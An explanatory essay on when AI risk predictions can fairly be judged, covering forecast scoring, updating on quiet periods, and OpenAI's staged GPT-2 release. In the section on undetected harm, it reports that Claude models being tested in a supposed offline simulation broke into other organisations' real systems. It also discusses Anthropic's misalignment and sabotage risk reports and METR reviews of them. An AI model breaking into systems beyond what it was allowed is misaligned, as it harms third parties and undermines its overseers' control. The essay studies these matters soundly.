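# When it is too early to declare an AI risk prediction wrong

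## What must a prediction say before it can be judged?

An AI risk prediction is a claim that artificial intelligence will cause, or may cause, some harm in the future, from a flood of machine-written spam to human extinction. Engineers who build AI systems and critics of the industry both make such claims, and a sceptic who replies that the harm will not come is also making a prediction. Governments and companies must decide whether to act on these predictions long before anybody knows the outcome, so people keep looking for early verdicts. Commentators declare a warning refuted when a year or two passes without the harm, or confirmed when an accident happens. An interim verdict is a judgement made on a prediction before the period it covers has ended.

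Whether an interim verdict is fair depends on what the forecaster committed to. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda that drew on a panel of experts, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) wrote that a forecast's target usually has to be well specified and possible to evaluate unambiguously for the forecast to be useful. Most earlier AI forecasts didn't meet that standard, because they usually targeted machine intelligence in general, for which no metric exists. Chess was an exception, and in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997.

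### The parts of a scorable prediction

A prediction that strangers can score needs an event, a probability, and a horizon, which is the period within which the event is to happen. The scoring date, when the prediction is finally judged, is normally the end of the horizon. The prediction also needs a condition if the forecaster means it to hold only when something else happens first. Finally, it needs resolution criteria, a written test for whether the event took place.

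Luke Muehlhauser encountered most of the ways a forecast can lack the details needed to judge it when he tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. His review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, was for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation that makes such forecasts about its own work. He searched for studies that had checked large collections of old forecasts, found a few, and commissioned another with a target of at least 400 checked forecasts. He concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from any of these studies.

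Old forecasts are often hard to judge because they describe the predicted event too vaguely. A 1964 forecast predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a program that does well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Another from the same year predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without giving an accuracy figure. Other forecasts were precise enough to check, such as a 1977 prediction that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. Muehlhauser allows that a vague forecast can still be judged when every reasonable reading of it leads to the same verdict, but in many cases the verdict depends on the reading.

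Forecasters gave probabilities even more rarely, and often used words like "possibly" and "likely" instead, which mean very different degrees of confidence to different people. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time was overconfident if they gave each one a 90% probability, but well calibrated if they gave each one 50%.

Even a prediction that looks exact can be hard to judge if it doesn't name the source that will be used to check it. A 1967 forecast put the American population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over, so they had to guess. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in his long-running study of expert judgement. One of his questions asked whether a given state would deploy a nuclear or biological weapon within ten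 or twenty-five years "according to the CIA Factbook", so the source was settled in advance.

Many AI warnings have no time frame. Researchers often express their fears as a "p(doom)", a personal probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% for Elon Musk, and 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field. These figures have no dates attached, so there is no set year in which to check Musk's 20%. They may also refer to different events. Hinton's figure is for extinction, while Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

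Leaving out a prediction's condition can lead readers to misjudge it later. For example, a researcher might warn that criminals will use a new model to break into hospitals unless its developer restricts access, and a newspaper might report the warning without the "unless" clause. If the developer then restricts access and no hospital is broken into, readers will conclude that the researcher was wrong.

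Muehlhauser acknowledges that most of Open Philanthropy's own forecasts are imprecise, because the factors that matter most to a grant are impossible or impractical to specify precisely. Someone warning about AI risk can reasonably make the same choice. A vague warning may still be useful to the people who hear it, but nobody can later judge it right or wrong.

### Two claims from September 2026

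On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces the post. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". The next day Coxon appeared on CNN with Anderson Cooper. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) told readers that they need not worry about that scenario in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, a post whose headline ends with "by 2030".

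Marcus paraphrased Coxon as saying that the human species might not be here in five years. i24NEWS's longer account, *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns*, mentions the end of the decade but emphasizes what would have to happen first. In that account, Coxon called present models too weak to cause extinction, but thought that AI might begin to improve itself without human help in the next year or two. The period in which Hubinger sees a chance that everyone dies would begin only after that. Two days after the interview, Coxon put the chance of extinction in the next ten years at 10% if AI companies don't get things in check, according to TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026).

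Within four days, one person's warning had acquired horizons ending in 2029 or 2030 (people differ on when a decade ends), September 2031 and September 2036. Press reports added other versions. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined the ten-year probability with the end-of-decade date and told readers that humanity's odds of reaching 2030 were almost 90 per cent. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 4% by the end of 2030, so the article more than doubled the risk for that period. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, applied Hubinger's horizon to Coxon's warning. *‘Gambling with our lives’*, a CNN report by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, changed Hubinger's "more than 10%" to "under 10%". TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) added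 the condition "without regulation", which is not in the sentence on X. Anyone who uses the headlines to grade these warnings in 2030 will be grading predictions that nobody made.

| Statement | Event | Probability | Horizon | Condition | Resolution criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon on X | AI kills everyone | "could" | end of the decade | none in that sentence | none |
| Coxon to TMZ | human extinction | 10% | ten years | companies fail to get things in check | none |
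| Hubinger on X | AI kills everyone | above 10% | ten years | none | none |
| Marcus's headline | AI does not kill everyone | none; reads as certainty | by 2030 | none | none |

Coxon's sentence on X reports what AI developers believe, so it is not strictly a forecast. A confidential survey of their staff could test it now. Marcus makes much the same distinction, considering Coxon well placed to describe the thinking inside the companies but less so to say how the world will end.

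The same rules apply to Marcus's own prediction. The headline has an event and a time horizon but no probability. Read literally, it puts the risk at zero, which is unlikely to be his full view. In the same post he grants that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, will presumably arrive eventually. A year earlier he had published *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, which centred on Elon Musk's imperfect control over a powerful AI. His objection in 2026 is mainly to the word "all", so his headline would still be true if a disaster killed nine people in ten. He argues that nobody has shown how a superintelligence that wanted to kill every human would manage to do it.

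Each side would have to supply the missing details before the two claims could be scored. Coxon's claim could become a 10% probability that AI causes the deaths of at least nine-tenths of humanity before 11 September 2036, if no major government has by then made developers obtain outside approval before training stronger models. A threshold short of total extinction means there would be survivors to score the prediction. Coxon might reject that reading of "in check", which is a good reason to agree on its meaning in advance. Marcus's claim could become a probability below 1% that the same thing happens before 1 January 2031. The 1% is only a placeholder, but it has some precedent. *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, a podcast debate, centered on whether p(doom) is about 50% or less than 1%.

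Stated this way, the disagreement is smaller. One party puts the chance of human extinction by the end of 2030 at roughly 4% and the other puts it under 1%, so both expect humanity to survive to the start of 2031. If it does, Marcus will have been right, and Coxon's forecast will still have more than five years to run.

### Four kinds of claim

Hubinger's post and Marcus's headline each forecast an event within a set time, so readers need only wait to score them, though the parties may then argue over the wording.

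An undated warning has no day on which it can be declared wrong. In February 2026, Amodei told the New York Times, "I think something will go wrong with someone's AI system" (quoted by Gold and colleagues). It is hard to imagine a future that would refute this. Even a minor mishap would fulfill it, but someone who meant to warn of a catastrophe should get no credit for that.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, made a conditional prediction the same week he joined its board. A conditional prediction claims that something will happen if a stated condition is met. "If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment," he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it." Years without superintelligence would not test this prediction, and neither would years with a superintelligence that its makers had aligned well, because in both cases the condition is not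 met. The second case makes conditional warnings hard to judge in practice, since the warning itself may have prompted the alignment work.

Another kind of claim is that a risk is high enough to act on. Axios compared the researchers' 10% with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe on an aircraft, which almost no passenger would accept. Nine in ten such flights would land safely, but a safe landing would not show that boarding had been sensible. Such a claim depends on the probability that the evidence supported at the time, how bad the harm would be, and how burdensome the precaution would be. Critics can dispute any of these without waiting for the outcome. Hinton himself challenged the probability when he said that anybody who offers figures like these is "really just making a wild guess".

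People confuse these kinds of statement without noticing. For example, a speaker might say that a 10% risk of extinction justifies regulation. An opponent hears a forecast of extinction and, a decade later, says it was wrong because humanity has survived.

### Six verdicts

A prediction is right if the event happened within the horizon, wrong if the horizon closed without it, and late if the event happened after that. For a prediction that something will not happen, such as Marcus's, right and wrong are reversed. Muehlhauser's review includes a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and passed 380 around 2005. People who relied on the date should be told that the forecast missed it, but calling the forecast simply wrong would mislead readers about carbon dioxide, which reached the predicted level about five years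 late.

A prediction is open if its horizon has not ended and the event has not happened. It is void if it was conditional and the condition was never met, in which case it counts neither for nor against the person who made it. It is unscorable if its wording does not allow any of the other verdicts. Christiano's sentence is open now and could stay open for ever, because without a horizon there is no date on which we could declare its condition unmet and the claim void. Axios's editors called the September warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". That is fair for Coxon's post, but Hubinger's is open and needs only a definition or two.

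### What one outcome can show

"Right" and "wrong" suit flat assertions. They suit probabilities badly, since somebody who gives an event a 10% chance has also given it a 90% chance of not happening. The usual tool here is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1.

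| Stated probability | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

A 10% forecast of an event that does not happen scores 0.01, which is very good. A 1% forecast scores slightly better and a 0% forecast scores best, but the lowest forecast always scores best on a single non-event, so this does not show that 10% was too high. The non-event is some evidence for the lower forecasts. The strength of that evidence has to be calculated separately, and it depends on how much time passed without the event and what could have happened in that time.

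The ranking can reverse over many events. Suppose a hundred events each have a true probability of 10%, and ten of them happen. The forecaster who said 10% every time does best, with an average score of 0.09. The one who said 1% averages about 0.098, and the one who always said "never" averages 0.10. On average, nobody can beat the true probability by stating a different one. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and some of the long-range exercises that Muehlhauser examined did not use one. Even after a hundred events, though, the average scores for 10% and "never" differ by only 0.01.

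Forecasters can also get a good average score by choosing easy questions, such as Muehlhauser's example of whether world population will exceed five billion in ten years. A score is therefore most informative when compared with a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation or random guesses on the same questions. The old forecasting exercises seldom allowed for this comparison.

Calibration is the other common measure. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 10% of the events to which they gave a 10% chance happened, and likewise at other probabilities. This can only be measured over many forecasts. If each event has a true probability of 10% and the events are independent, the chance that none of them happens stays above 5% until there are 29 forecasts. For 1% forecasts, it takes 299. A weather forecaster makes that many forecasts in a year, but someone who makes ten-year forecasts of catastrophe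 would need centuries. Asking many people at once does not help, because a thousand forecasts of extinction by 2036 all share a single outcome.

Forecasts of human extinction pose a further problem, because people can only look back on the ones that did not come true. Every past forecast of extinction has failed, but the record would look the same whether the forecasters had been foolish or humanity had been lucky. This favours sceptics, since nobody would survive to see them proved wrong. The problem is smaller for disasters that leave survivors, though these may also be so rare that there are few cases to study.

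It is uncertain how far skill at forecasting the near future carries over to distant questions, so testing people on questions that resolve sooner may not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. As Muehlhauser notes in Open Philanthropy's review, most questions in Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments had horizons of one to six months. Tetlock's earlier study did ask about periods of up to 25 years, but when he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Accuracy fell toward chance at around five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected from the way people cite the result. Those questions were also about elections, growth rates and defence budgets, which have long histories to extrapolate from, while a forecast about the first superintelligence has no such history to draw on.

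## How much does a quiet period count against a prediction?

Twelve days after Coxon's post on X, *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) compared the fear of AI to a sermon from about 1014. King Æthelred had fled from the Vikings to Normandy, and Wulfstan, the Archbishop of York, told his listeners that the world was nearing its end. "Spoiler alert: it wasn't," Robbins adds. The comparison suggests the argument that we can discount people who warn of the end now, because people have warned of it for a very long time and it has not come.

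Few critics rest their whole case on the years without a catastrophe. The objection in Robbins's subtitle is that most people have bigger problems. The headline of O'Connell (2026), *For 10 years, I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, mentions a decade of warnings, but the objections in the summary beneath it are to hype and the industry's desire for investment. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, notes that the warnings go back years, notably to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but says the real counter-argument is about how the industry frames the debate, not about the probabilities. Those objections could be right however large the risk is. The years without a catastrophe are separate evidence, and we can calculate roughly how much they count against a prediction.

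### Updating on silence

A quiet period is time that has passed without anybody observing the predicted harm. Suppose a forecaster gives a harm a 50% chance of happening within ten years and thinks it equally likely in each of those years. Out of a hundred equally likely futures, the harm happens within ten years in fifty, five for each year. Two quiet years rule out the ten futures in which the harm would have happened by then. Ninety futures remain, and the harm happens in forty of them, so the forecaster should lower the estimate to 40/90, or about 44%.

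The same reasoning works for any forecast with a horizon. Let *p* be the starting probability that the harm comes within it. The forecast also needs a timing distribution, which is the way it spreads that probability over the years, and *F* is the share of the timing distribution that the quiet period has already used up. In the example, *p* is 0.5 and *F* is 0.2. Then:

Probability that the harm still comes within the horizon = *p*(1 − *F*) / (1 − *pF*)

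The numerator is the probability that the harm was coming but had not arrived yet. The denominator is the probability that it had not arrived yet, whether or not it was coming.

How much a quiet period counts against a prediction depends heavily on *F*. The table compares three forecasters who each give a 50% chance over ten years. The first spreads that probability evenly. The second expects the danger to grow and puts most of the probability near the end, with *F* = (*t*/10)³ after *t* years. The third puts 60% of the probability in the first two years and spreads the rest evenly over the remaining eight.

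| Timing of the 50% | After 2 quiet years | After 5 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 44% | 33% | 17% |
| Mostly late | 50% | 47% | 33% |
| Mostly early | 29% | 20% | 9% |

A critic who said after two quiet years that the forecast had been discredited would have a decent case against the forecaster who expected the harm early. The critic would have no case against the one who expected it late, whose probability has fallen by about 0.2 of a percentage point. But a newspaper would describe all three forecasts the same way, as "a 50% chance within ten years".

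The warnings of September 2026 have this problem. Hubinger gave a probability for a whole period but didn't say how it was distributed within that period. If he meant to spread his 10% evenly, two quiet years would lower it to about 8% and five would lower it to about 5%. Coxon expected the danger to follow once AI began to improve itself. That places most of the probability late in the period, so a quiet 2027 would hardly change it.

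A probability can fall over time even if the original forecast was right. The chance of rolling at least one six in ten throws of a fair die is 84%. After five throws without a six, the chance of getting one in the remaining five is 60%. The original 84% was still correct, and the chance fell because fewer throws are left. To find out whether a forecaster had the risk right, we have to compare their forecast with a different one.

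### A sceptic and a worrier

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of some disaster at 1% in any year, and a worrier puts it at 10%. The sceptic then gives a quiet year a probability of 99%, and the worrier gives it 90%. The ratio of the two, called a likelihood ratio, is 1.1, and it measures how strongly a quiet year favours the sceptic. If the years are independent, the ratios multiply, so three quiet years favour the sceptic by about 1.3 to 1 and ten by about 2.6 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1, which many people would treat as close to settling the matter, takes about 31 quiet years.

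An onlooker's conclusion should also depend on their starting view. Someone who initially thought the sceptic and the worrier equally likely to be right would, after ten quiet years, give the sceptic a 72% chance. Someone who had favoured the worrier by four to one would still favour the worrier, at about 61%.

A single disaster counts for far more than a single quiet year because both the worrier and the sceptic gave disaster a low probability. The worrier's probability was ten times the sceptic's, so a disaster favours the worrier by 10 to 1, and it would take 24 quiet years to cancel that out. Each quiet year counts more against a bolder prediction. If the worrier had said 50% a year, the sceptic would be ahead by 20 to 1 before the end of the fifth quiet year.

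A quiet period is good evidence against people who expect a disaster very soon but poor evidence against people who think one is merely possible, and the two groups are easy to confuse. Hubinger's 10%, spread evenly over ten years, comes to about 1.05% a year, which is almost the same as the sceptic's rate in this example. A quiet decade would favour somebody who put the risk at zero over Hubinger by only 1.1 to 1. For the period to the end of 2030, with Coxon's side at roughly 4% and Marcus's at 1%, survival would favour Marcus by about 1.03 to 1, which is too little to justify changing anybody's mind.

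### How risk adds up

People also misjudge quiet periods because they misjudge how much trouble a given annual risk should lead them to expect. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, studied forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of them came due in 2022. To combine the risk over several periods, a forecaster should multiply the chances of escaping it. With a probability *f* in each of *T* independent periods, the chance that the event happens at least once is:

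Cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

The paper's example is a 1% annual chance of nuclear war, which comes to 63.4% over a century. Adding up the annual risks would give 100%. Averaging them would give 1%, and the psychological research that the paper draws on has repeatedly found that people also underestimate how quickly risk accumulates.

| Annual risk | 3 years | 10 years | 31 years | 100 years |
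|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 27% | 63% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% | nearly 100% |

Tetlock and colleagues describe another habit that affects how much a quiet period counts. Some people barely raise their estimate as the forecast period gets longer, and might say 50% for five years, 60% for ten and 60% for twenty-five. A constant risk that reaches 50% in five years would reach 75% in ten and 97% in twenty-five. Taken literally, the forecaster's numbers put five-sixths of the danger in the first five years and none after the tenth. With *p* = 0.6 and *F* = 5/6, the updating formula gives 20% after five quiet years. After ten, *F* = 1 and the formula gives zero. The forecaster probably doesn't believe this. They have a general sense that the situation is dangerous and gave a number each time somebody asked. But critics are still entitled to hold them to what those numbers imply.

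The rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on annual risk after a run of years without an event. If the risk is the same every year, and we call it *f*, the chance of *n* years without an event is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *f* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the annual risk were above this limit, the chance of going *n* years without an event would be less than 5%. The limit is about 10% after 30 years and about 1% after 300. The rule gives a slightly high limit for short runs, such as 30% for ten years, when the exact figure is 26%.

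Bostrom's book came out in 2014, twelve years before the warnings of 2026. The exact limit for twelve quiet years is 22% a year, so the period counts against any estimate that put the annual chance of an AI catastrophe above that throughout. Hubinger's estimate of 10% over a whole decade is far below that limit.

### When the danger grows

All of these calculations except the timing table assume the risk stays the same from year to year. That is reasonable for earthquakes, but not for a technology whose abilities change every few months. Most people who worry about AI think the risk will rise as the systems improve.

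Another worrier might put the risk at 0.1% in the first year and double it every year after that. By the tenth year the annual risk is 51%, and the cumulative risk over the decade is about 72%. The sceptic still says 1% every year. Five quiet years favour this worrier very slightly, by 1.02 to 1, because the sceptic gave a higher total risk for those years. Eight quiet years favour the sceptic by 1.2 to 1, and ten by more than 3 to 1. The two disagree profoundly about the danger, but their predictions for the first half of the decade are almost the same, so neither can cite those quiet years as support.

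A forecaster can excuse a quiet period by saying the risk rises over time only if they said so at the start, because anyone can claim after five calm years that the danger was always going to come later.

### Whether the harm could have happened

A year in which a disaster was impossible doesn't show how likely the disaster is when it is possible. The comparison between the sceptic and the worrier should therefore use exposure, the time during which the capability, access and motive needed for the harm were all present, instead of calendar time. Suppose the two disagree about the risk in years when AI could cause the disaster. If ten years have passed but AI could have caused it only in the last one, the ratio in the sceptic's favour is 1.1 to 1, not 2.6 to 1.

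Capability is the hardest of these to establish. In an assessment published in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models as low. The rating in February had been very low, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August rating for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their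 review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document.

Suppose one AI model has the aims its makers intended and another would seize control of its developer's computers if it could, but neither is able to. Both will go through a year without a catastrophe. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the quiet year alone doesn't help an observer tell them apart. Earlier quiet years also give no assurance about what a later model will do if it is able to seize control.

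Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This is reasonable up to a point, because successive models trained by similar methods should resemble each other somewhat. But one limitation the company lists is that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", in which case the older models would be a poor guide to the newer ones. How much weight the older models deserve is a matter of judgement. Someone who thought that a quiet year with them provided a tenth as much evidence as a quiet year with a fully capable model would count ten quiet years as one.

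The limits on capability may not last. In October 2025, METR (2025) relied partly on limited capabilities when it reviewed Anthropic's case for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. By August 2026, Anthropic had a stronger system that it called Model 2 and did not plan to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automating AI research. Coxon expected the danger to start with self-improving AI. On that view,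 nearly all of the quiet period up to 2026 came before exposure to the danger began.

A quiet period can count against a prediction even if dangerous systems did not exist during it, because the arrival of those systems is often part of the prediction. Someone who said in 2016 that AI would probably cause a catastrophe by 2026 was forecasting both that capable systems would exist by then and that they would do harm. If the systems came late, that forecast failed. The narrower claim that such systems are dangerous once they exist remains untested, so a critic can count the missed date against the forecaster without rejecting that claim.

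Exposure also depends on how many people use a system, so a short period can contain a lot of it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it counted several weeks of public use without major incidents as some evidence that the risk was low. This was better evidence than the number of years since somebody's first warning, because it came from real use of the model under review. A few weeks of use could show that serious problems were not common, but could not show much about harms that are rare, need months of preparation, or arise only inside the company.

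METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and gives 16 February to 16 March as its assessment window. Any reassurance readers take from the results is therefore limited to that month's models.

Access and motive can be just as difficult to measure from outside. In May 2025 Anthropic began to release models with filters that should block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reported that for the next eleven months the filters did not run on about 133 million chats with contractors. The public learned of the gap in August 2026, so anyone who estimated earlier that year how often the models had run without the filters would have got it wrong. If none of those chats helped anybody towards a weapon, the rule of three would put the risk at no more than about one in 44 million per chat. That would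 be weak evidence about the risk from people who want to build such a weapon, because contractors doing paid work probably include very few of them, and it may well be that none of the 133 million chats were with such a person.

### Harm that nobody noticed

The updating formula also assumes that people would know if the harm had happened. That is safe enough for extinction, but a stolen model, a back door in software or a break-in by an AI agent may take months to discover.

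Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. The company had been testing its Claude models' hacking skills in what it told them was a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the models online, and some broke into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts and reported three such incidents in July 2026. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

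The record of that incident was in the company's files for about seven months before anyone knew of it. The break-in had already happened when METR counted Opus 4.6's quiet weeks in March. This doesn't make METR's statement false, because the statement was about public use of the released model and the incident happened in a test of an earlier version. But it shows that a record can look clean only because nobody has searched it properly.

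Replacing *F* with *dF* in the formula allows for this, where *d* is the chance that people would have noticed the harm by now if it had happened. The formula then gives the probability that the harm has already happened unnoticed or will happen within the horizon. For the forecaster who spreads a 50% probability evenly over ten years, five quiet years lower the probability to 33% if detection is certain and to 43% if people would notice only half the time. If people would never notice, it stays at 50%.

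A quiet period is stronger evidence against a prediction when people have searched thoroughly for incidents. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the earlier, narrower search provided, although Claude did the closer review and could conceivably share a blind spot with the models it was checking. Anthropic also reported that Claude never tried to hide what it had done in these incidents. A model that did try would be harder to catch, so finding nothing is weaker evidence against deliberate concealment than against accidents of this sort.

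Extinction raises a different difficulty, because people can only look back on a past without it. Some philosophers argue that survivors learn nothing from having survived, an effect they call anthropic shadow ("anthropic" refers to human observers, not the company). On this view, the ten quiet years that favoured the sceptic by 2.6 to 1 would favour nobody if the disaster in question were extinction. The usual reply is to imagine a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that they have all missed. The prisoner could not have observed being hit, but should still suspect that they meant to miss. Philosophers have not settled the dispute. The reply seems stronger for forecasts that living people make about the next few years, because the worrier at 10% a year can say in advance that there is only a 35% chance of anyone being here in ten years, and anyone still here then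 will have seen something the worrier thought unlikely. The shadow argument has more force for the distant past, where nobody made a prediction and then waited. In any case, it doesn't apply to near misses or smaller disasters.

### The sceptic's reply

A sceptic might accept this arithmetic and still object that no quiet period would ever count against the forecast. Rising risk, low exposure and poor detection are each a reason to discount a quiet period, and a determined forecaster can find one of them every year.

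The complaint is sound. Suppose that every January a forecaster announces a 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years and expects it mostly near the end, as in the second row of the first table. The forecaster gives the coming year a 0.05% chance, so a quiet year counts almost nothing against the forecast. The next January, the forecaster announces 50% again for a new ten-year period. After a decade, the forecaster has announced 50% ten times, but the risks assigned to each year as it came add up to only about 0.5%. A person who thought the whole subject was nonsense could have made nearly the same forecast for each of those years.

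The remedy is to hold the forecaster to the first announcement. It gave a 50% chance of a catastrophe by the end of that decade, so a quiet decade favours somebody who said "never" by 2 to 1. The next nine announcements can't be counted as further failures, because their deadlines haven't passed and most of the years they cover overlap. If the forecaster then makes a second forecast of the same kind and another full decade is quiet, the ratio becomes 4 to 1. Evidence builds up more slowly this way than most sceptics would like, but moving the date doesn't erase it.

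A forecaster can have good reasons to postpone a predicted date. Someone who says 10% over the next ten years, and says it again a year later, may simply believe in a steady risk of about 1% a year, in which case each quiet year counts only slightly against them. Others may push back their dates because they learn that AI progress has slowed, though whether such a delay is honest depends on what they had said would justify one. The formula needs *p* and *F* fixed before the quiet period begins, and a forecaster who plans to appeal to exposure or detection should be equally specific beforehand. They could say, for example, that quiet time counts against the prediction only once an AI system can copy itself to outside servers in a standard test, and that they would expect somebody to detect a serious incident within a year.

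## Was OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 wrong?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would misuse it. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, which also allows it to write. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, and the warning now has a reputation as a false alarm. Enough time has passed to judge the warning, but OpenAI gave no probability or date and did not define the harm, so the verdict depends on how people interpret what it claimed.

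### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes GPT-2 as a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and says it was trained on 8 million web pages. On subjects that come up often online, such as Brexit, it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time. It also repeated itself, changed topic abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

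OpenAI listed four possible malicious uses: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It introduced this list with "We can also imagine", and introduced harmless uses, such as writing assistants, with the slightly more confident "We can anticipate". It was more definite about the general trend, writing that such technologies were making it cheaper to produce fake content and run disinformation campaigns.

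OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and wrote, "We are not sure that it is the right decision today." It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

The press simplified OpenAI's warning. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described a model "so good at generating fake news" that OpenAI had decided not to release it. GPT-2 became known as "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's post. The phrase still headed AbuAssar's forum thread *GPT-2* (2026) in June 2026, where one commenter thought that caution had been fairer in 2019 than it was over Anthropic's new Claude Mythos model. It implies that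 release would cause serious harm, whereas OpenAI had written only that it might. Still, a company that withholds a model should expect people to pay more attention to that decision than to its caveats.

### Nine months of releases

OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 with the announcement and three larger ones over the next nine months. In May it began to call this a staged release, meaning that it would study the effects of each version before releasing the next. The credibility scores below come from a survey by Cornell University researchers, who asked people to rate text from the three larger versions.

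| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | no score given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

When OpenAI released the full model, it said it was more inclined to do so because the model's output was only slightly more credible than the August version's. This kind of comparison can mislead, because a developer who compares each model only with the previous one can make many small increases that add up to a large one. In this case, though, the increases were getting smaller.

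The scores also show that people found even the middle-sized versions fairly believable. In an earlier Cornell test, which OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better samples for that test. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the whole exercise, describes a later Cornell test that used a fully automatic process. In that test, many readers who noticed mistakes explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

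OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time, but considered this too low to rely on alone. A detector has to check a lot of human writing to find a little machine writing. Suppose that a machine wrote 100 out of 10,000 posts, and that the detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would catch 95 of the machine's posts but also flag 495 human ones, so people would have written more than four in five of the posts it flagged. OpenAI thought that a working system might need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

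Another group of partners, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, tested whether extremists could use GPT-2. They trained it further on four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for each. This showed that the misuse was possible, but not that anybody was doing it.

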